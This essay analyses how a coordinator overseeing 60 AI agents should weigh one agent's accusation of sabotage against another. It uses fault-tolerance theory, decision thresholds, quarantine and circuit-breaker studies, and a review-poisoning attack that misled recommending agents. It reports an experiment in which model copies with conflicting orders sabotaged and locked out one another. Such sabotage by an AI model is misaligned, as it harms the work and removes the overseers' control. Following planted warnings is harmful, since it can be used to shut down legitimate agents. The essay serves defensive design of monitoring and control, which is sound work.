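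Waiting for a second alarm before acting means missing some real sabotage, or all of it if A is the only watcher. Two watchers as careful as A would both report only 81% of real cases. With three such watchers, at least two would report 97%.

False alarms also add up when a single monitor makes many decisions. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents a model that follows a team's work and decides after every step whether to let it continue or raise an alarm. A monitor like this that raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps would interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-step tasks.

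### What *f* + 1 reporters guarantee

Some of the reporting agents may be lying. A machine has a Byzantine fault if it behaves arbitrarily, for instance by sending different messages to different machines. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) describes how to run one service on several computers, called replicas, when up to *f* of them may have such faults. A user of the service accepts a result once *f* + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of those replicas must be working correctly.

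If an intruder might control up to three agents in the fleet, the coordinator would wait for reports from four agents before quarantining B, so that three compromised agents could not trigger the quarantine on their own.

But an honest agent watching B can be wrong, unlike an honest replica in Castro and Liskov's system. Replicas there all start in the same state, carry out the same operations in the same order and always get the same output from the same input, so every honest one gives the correct result. Suppose the intruder's three agents all accuse B, and ten honest agents are also watching, each with an independent 5% chance of mistaking harmless work for sabotage. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten supplies the fourth report by mistake.

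If the coordinator waited for seven reports, at least four would have to come from honest agents. Four of the ten would independently make the same mistake only about 0.1% of the time. However, the intruder's agents can also protect a guilty agent by keeping quiet. The company needs at least seven agents watching B to collect four reports while three watchers stay silent, and ten to collect seven, but few agents will ever have that many witnesses.

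Castro and Liskov warn that replication brings little benefit if the replicas tend to fail together, and suggest running them with different software, administrators and locations. Agents that run on the same model or read the same log also tend to fail together.

It is also hard to know *f*. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the number of compromised agents can grow as one infects another. Castro and Liskov deal with a similar problem by restoring every replica on a schedule, even if nobody suspects it, so an intruder has to capture a third of them within a few minutes. Regularly restarting agents might help in the same way, but not if each one then reloads a false accusation from its memory files.

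The coordinator also cannot use an agent's stated confidence to identify honest reporters. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, assume that agents cannot tell a mistaken peer from a lying one. They had seven agents answer 30 commonsense questions and exchange answers. One agent lied and always claimed complete confidence. When the agents weighted answers by their senders' stated confidence, average accuracy fell from 69% to 14%. When each agent scored the others' answers itself and could discard the worst, accuracy stayed at about 69%. This works for questions that an agent can think through on its own, but an agent that did not see B has little basis for scoring other agents' reports about it.

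A vote among the agents could go wrong even if none of them lied. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had decisive facts that the others lacked. Groups running on the best model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If the fleet voted on B, an agent that alone knew about the maintenance schedule could be outvoted.

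Agents may also fail to reach any decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), this was the main failure in groups with some Byzantine members. A rule that requires a certain number of reports therefore has to specify what happens to B if that number is never reached.

### A threshold for acting

Counting reporters doesn't account for the downsides of a response. Doctors have a method that does, because they often have to decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

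For the coordinator, let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the loss that a stop would prevent if the accusation is true. Stopping costs *C* if the accusation is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Stopping is better if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

In this example, losses are measured in hours of one agent's work, and *L* is 20. Pausing B for an hour loses 1 hour of work, so it is justified only if the probability of sabotage is at least 1/21, or about 5%. Stopping all 60 agents for an hour loses 60 hours, so it requires a probability of at least 60/80, or 75%. Given A's report, the probability of sabotage is about 15%, which justifies pausing B but not stopping the fleet.

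The formula compares a response only with doing nothing. Two independent reports would raise the probability to 77%, just enough for the formula to justify a general stop, but pausing B would still be better if it prevented the same loss. A general stop makes sense only if it prevents harm that pausing B would not. For example, an intruder might also control other agents and be able to do damage worth 1,000. A general stop causes 59 more in losses than pausing B, so the coordinator should order it if the probability of such a wider attack is above about 6%.

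*L* also has to be the loss prevented minus the loss the stop itself causes when the accusation is true. A general stop causes a loss of 60 even if B is guilty, so an *L* of 20 means that the sabotage would have caused a loss of 80. If the sabotage would have caused a loss of only 20, stopping the fleet would do more damage than the sabotage, and no amount of evidence would justify it.

The calculation also assumes that the probability is accurate, that the pause prevents the whole loss, and that the company cares only about average costs. A company that could not survive losing its backups should act on weaker evidence. If a pause would probably come too late to prevent the loss, *L* is smaller and the company needs stronger evidence.

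### Checking before acting

The coordinator can often find out more before it decides. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how an imperfect test changes a doctor's choice. If the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above an upper threshold, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. In between, the doctor should test first and follow the result.

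Suppose the coordinator is considering a ten-hour quarantine, which causes a loss of 10 if B is innocent. With *L* still at 20, quarantine is justified only if the probability of sabotage is at least 33%. The coordinator can first check the maintenance calendar for scheduled work. The calendar has no entry in 95% of sabotage cases. It also has no entry in 10% of harmless cases, because people sometimes forget to add one. A missing entry therefore multiplies the odds of sabotage by 9.5, and an entry divides them by 18.

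If looking uses no resources and causes no delay, it is worthwhile for any probability between 5% and 90%, because only in that range can the result change the decision. If the entry is missing, the probability rises from A's 15% to 63%, and the coordinator should quarantine B. If the entry is there, the probability falls to 1%, and B can go back to work.

Delay narrows the range in which checking first is best. If there is a 50% chance that the damage will happen during the check, the range is only about 10% to 46%. If the damage is certain to happen before the check finishes, the check is useless and the coordinator has to decide on the evidence it has. Pausing B during the check removes most of this problem but loses one agent-hour.

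### Five responses

With *L* at 20 throughout, the possible responses look like this.

| Response | What it means for B | Cost if needless | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | B works on while the coordinator reads the log and the calendar | A few minutes | Very low |
| Restrict | B does its other work but cannot touch the backups | 0.25 | 1% |
| Pause | B stops for an hour and keeps its memory and its tasks | 1 | 5% |
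| Quarantine | B has no contact with other agents or tools for ten hours | 10 | 33% |
| General stop | All 60 agents stop for an hour | 60 | 75% |

The fleet of 60 agents would have an average of 0.6 false alarms a day. Pausing the accused agent for an hour each time would waste an average of 0.6 agent-hours of work a day. Stopping all 60 agents for an hour on every day with a false alarm would waste an average of 27 agent-hours a day.

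If B is at fault, isolating it may not be enough, since other agents may already have used its files. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what each agent has read. After an alert about a faulty output, the system finds every agent that used that output, directly or through other agents. It can then quarantine them all, or let them continue and block only the harmful actions that could follow. Zhan and colleagues compared both options with the ordinary controls of A2A, Google's software for connecting agents, in 42 runs that each contained a planted faulty output.

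| Response to the alert | Runs with no faulty action afterwards | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Quarantine every agent that used the output | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Block only the harmful actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The difference between quarantine and selective blocking in these runs could be due to chance, but it was large when the fault spread very fast. In that case, quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work, while selective blocking kept all of it.

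Those runs used scripted programs instead of language models. Zhan and colleagues also tested real models in a smart home, where agents prepared meeting rooms using a shared calendar that contained a false booking. Neither quarantine nor selective blocking let a wrong lamp command or announcement through after the alert. When the false booking reached the main planning agent, quarantine stopped the household's assistant from answering at all, but with selective blocking it still answered five of six questions correctly.

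Every alert in these comparisons was true. After a false alert, the work the system isolates would also be healthy, so the losses would be larger than the table suggests. Some losses would be permanent, because the system never releases the suspect outputs it quarantines. In the fleet, the coordinator would need a way to release B's files after clearing B.

The system must also keep up with the agents. When Zhan and colleagues overloaded it with a workflow of 63 agents, its central record fell up to 91 seconds behind. The system never wrongly declared a fault contained, but it prevented every faulty action after the alert in only 1 of 22 runs.

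### Quarantine is not punishment

A coordinator that quarantines B at 63% will be wrong more than a third of the time. That is acceptable only if quarantine does not count as a finding of guilt. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson keeps the two apart. Punishment follows a ladder that runs from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to a ban. An agent that seems to be malfunctioning goes into quarantine instead, and this does not move it up the ladder. Its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but it can return to full participation after a repair. (This is milder than isolation, and closer to what the table calls a restriction.)

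By the same reasoning, a ban needs stronger evidence. If banning an innocent agent wasted 200 hours of work and *L* remained 20, the coordinator would need to be 91% sure.

Johnson suggests treating random errors as a sign of malfunction and errors that consistently favour one outcome as a sign of bad intent. A single switched-off check cannot show a pattern, so the coordinator could not classify B this way.

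Johnson's quarantine has a time limit, after which an unrepaired agent moves to the ladder of sanctions. This puts pressure on an owner who ignores a broken agent, but it would be unfair to B, which is only under suspicion and would be punished for the coordinator's delay. When B's time runs out, the coordinator should return it to restricted work unless there is new evidence. The rule that new reviewers decide disputes over accepted entries is a better one to borrow, because whoever ordered the quarantine would not also hear B's appeal.

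Johnson's simulation provides no evidence for any of this. The sanctions were not used in any run, and switching them off changed nothing. But Johnson's tables report that 3% to 7% of honest or malfunctioning agents wrongly received serious sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with the sanctions never being used.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker in software stops requests to a failing service, waits, and then lets a few through to see whether the service has recovered. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes breakers for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They would trip when measurements showed, for example, a sudden rise in transactions or unusual use of resources by one group. The mildest response would slow particular agents, and the strongest would pause all nonessential activity. Full operation would resume only after the anomaly had been identified through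 analysis and, if necessary, contained.

A breaker that counts B's deletions per minute does not depend on what anyone says about B, so fifty-eight reposts of A's accusation would not trip it. A breaker that counts messages between agents is riskier, because the reposts would trip it and shut down the fleet even if no agent believed them. When traffic in the alert channel is heavy, the system should slow that channel without interrupting the agents' other work.

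Breakers can also block the agents that depend on a failed one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulates 17 agents, some of which need the results of others. When one failed, the breaker blocked the six that depended on it directly or indirectly, and the other ten kept working.

Acting on an accusation is therefore more disruptive when other agents depend on the accused. If six agents had to wait while B was paused, *C* would be 7 and the threshold would rise from 5% to 26%, so A's single report would no longer justify a pause. The coordinator could still restrict B's access to the backups, provided the six agents did not depend on that access.

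### What a corroboration rule achieves

Agents may act on a warning without waiting for a coordinator. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested how fabricated warnings affect agents that recommend travel services from online reviews. When reviews described invented safety hazards at the legitimate companies, the agents recommended the attacker's company in 60.4% of cases. When the reviews instead accused the legitimate companies of unethical conduct, the figure was 8.2%, about the same as for reviews that only praised the attacker's company. In most of the successful attacks, the agent explicitly rejected a sound company because of the invented hazard.

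This suggests that "the backups are in danger" may influence other agents in the fleet more than "B is dishonest". The comparison is loose because the agents in the study were choosing among tour guides and taxi drivers, not judging a colleague.

Rejecting a tour guide on weak evidence can be reasonable. If another guide is just as good, *C* is close to zero, so even a small chance of danger justifies the rejection. The agents in the fleet could reason the same way. If another agent can do B's job, each of them loses little by avoiding B. But if all 58 avoid B, it is quarantined even though no one decided to quarantine it.

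Zendel and colleagues then used the agents' prompts to instruct them to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts closely resembled one another. The agents could mention an unverified claim but needed independent support before rejecting a company because of it. Across 450 answers from three models, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The agents still mentioned the hazard in 98% of answers, but rejected a sound company because of it in 4%, down from 91%.

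The attacker in this test did not know about the instruction. An attacker who knew about it could also try to fabricate the support, and Zendel and colleagues left that case open.

Distrusting similar accounts could also backfire in a fleet. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model started work at the same time, and 18 of them gave a code branch exactly the same name. If two such agents both saw B delete a backup, they might post nearly identical warnings within seconds, and readers following the instruction would distrust both. A record of what each agent saw is a better guide to whether the reports are independent.

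A true warning from a single source also has to wait under this rule. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure the harm from the delay. In the fleet, the company could lose the backups if B keeps full access to them until a second source appears, but it risks much less if the first report leads to a pause and only quarantine requires corroboration. Corroboration should not have to come from another agent, since the log or the calendar may be the only other source.

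### When one report should be enough

According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment does so much harm.

As with malaria, a low probability of losing the last copy of the backups is enough to justify acting. If the loss would mean 1,000 hours of work, pausing B is justified if the probability is at least 0.1%, and a general stop if it is at least 6%. The 15% probability based on A's report would justify either.

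There may also be no time to find a second witness. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, an alert came 15 seconds after an assistant started working from a faulty schedule. By then, 15 of 81 tasks had used the faulty data, and the next wrong command to a lamp typically followed within eight seconds.

But if one report is enough to stop B, a liar can get B stopped by describing a large enough disaster. The coordinator should therefore work out *L* from what B can do, not from the notice. If B has no permission to delete the last copy, the risk of losing it is no reason to stop B.

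A liar could also keep B paused indefinitely by sending a new report every hour. To prevent this, the coordinator could allow one pause per observation and require new evidence for another. Johnson's design has a related safeguard for urgent reports of seriously harmful content. A designated reviewer quickly assesses the report, hides the content if the report seems credible, and leaves the final decision to a full review. An agent loses more reputation for an unfounded urgent report than for an unfounded ordinary complaint. In the fleet, such a penalty should apply only to dishonest or reckless reports, since most honest reports of rare sabotage will be wrong.

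Stopping an agent can itself be dangerous. B might be halfway through moving the backups, with part of the data in each place, or it might be the agent that is supposed to switch the check back on. The harm then depends on when B is stopped, and the coordinator may not know how great it would be.

For these reasons, one report should be enough for a response that is fast, narrow and easy to undo. The best option for this fleet is a one-hour ban on deleting or overwriting backups, applied to all 60 agents. If the ban delays three hours of work in total, it is justified by a chance of only 0.3% that it will protect data worth 1,000 hours. Because it covers every agent, it also works if A has accused the wrong one. B can continue with everything else, including switching the check back on.

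### Who should have the power to stop an agent

All these calculations assume a coordinator that counts the losses to everyone. Anthropic's test shows what can happen when the accuser decides instead: three copies of a model with conflicting orders came to suspect and sabotage one another. An agent that locks out a supposed saboteur bears none of the harm to the other side, so from its own point of view *C* is zero and any suspicion is enough to justify the lockout.

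The conflict arose partly because the three orders could not all succeed, but mistaken suspicion seems to have driven the escalation. Some copies realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, which allowed them to stop fighting. In many of these runs, they removed their malicious code, apologised and asked a human to step in.

Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or never settled. More capable models were not always gentler, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before reaching an agreement.

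In the fleet, A should be able to report B and trigger a short, automatic restriction, but not impose a longer one. The coordinator should check what instructions A and B were following before it looks for a culprit. In Anthropic's test, pausing all three copies and comparing their instructions would have revealed the problem.

A general stop also requires someone with authority over every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls from shared platforms, where several organisations agree on rules, and from the open internet, which has no central authority. The company can stop its own 60 agents at any time. If they share a platform with other companies' agents, it has to agree with those companies in advance on who may stop the whole platform and on what evidence. On the open internet, it can only disconnect its own agents.
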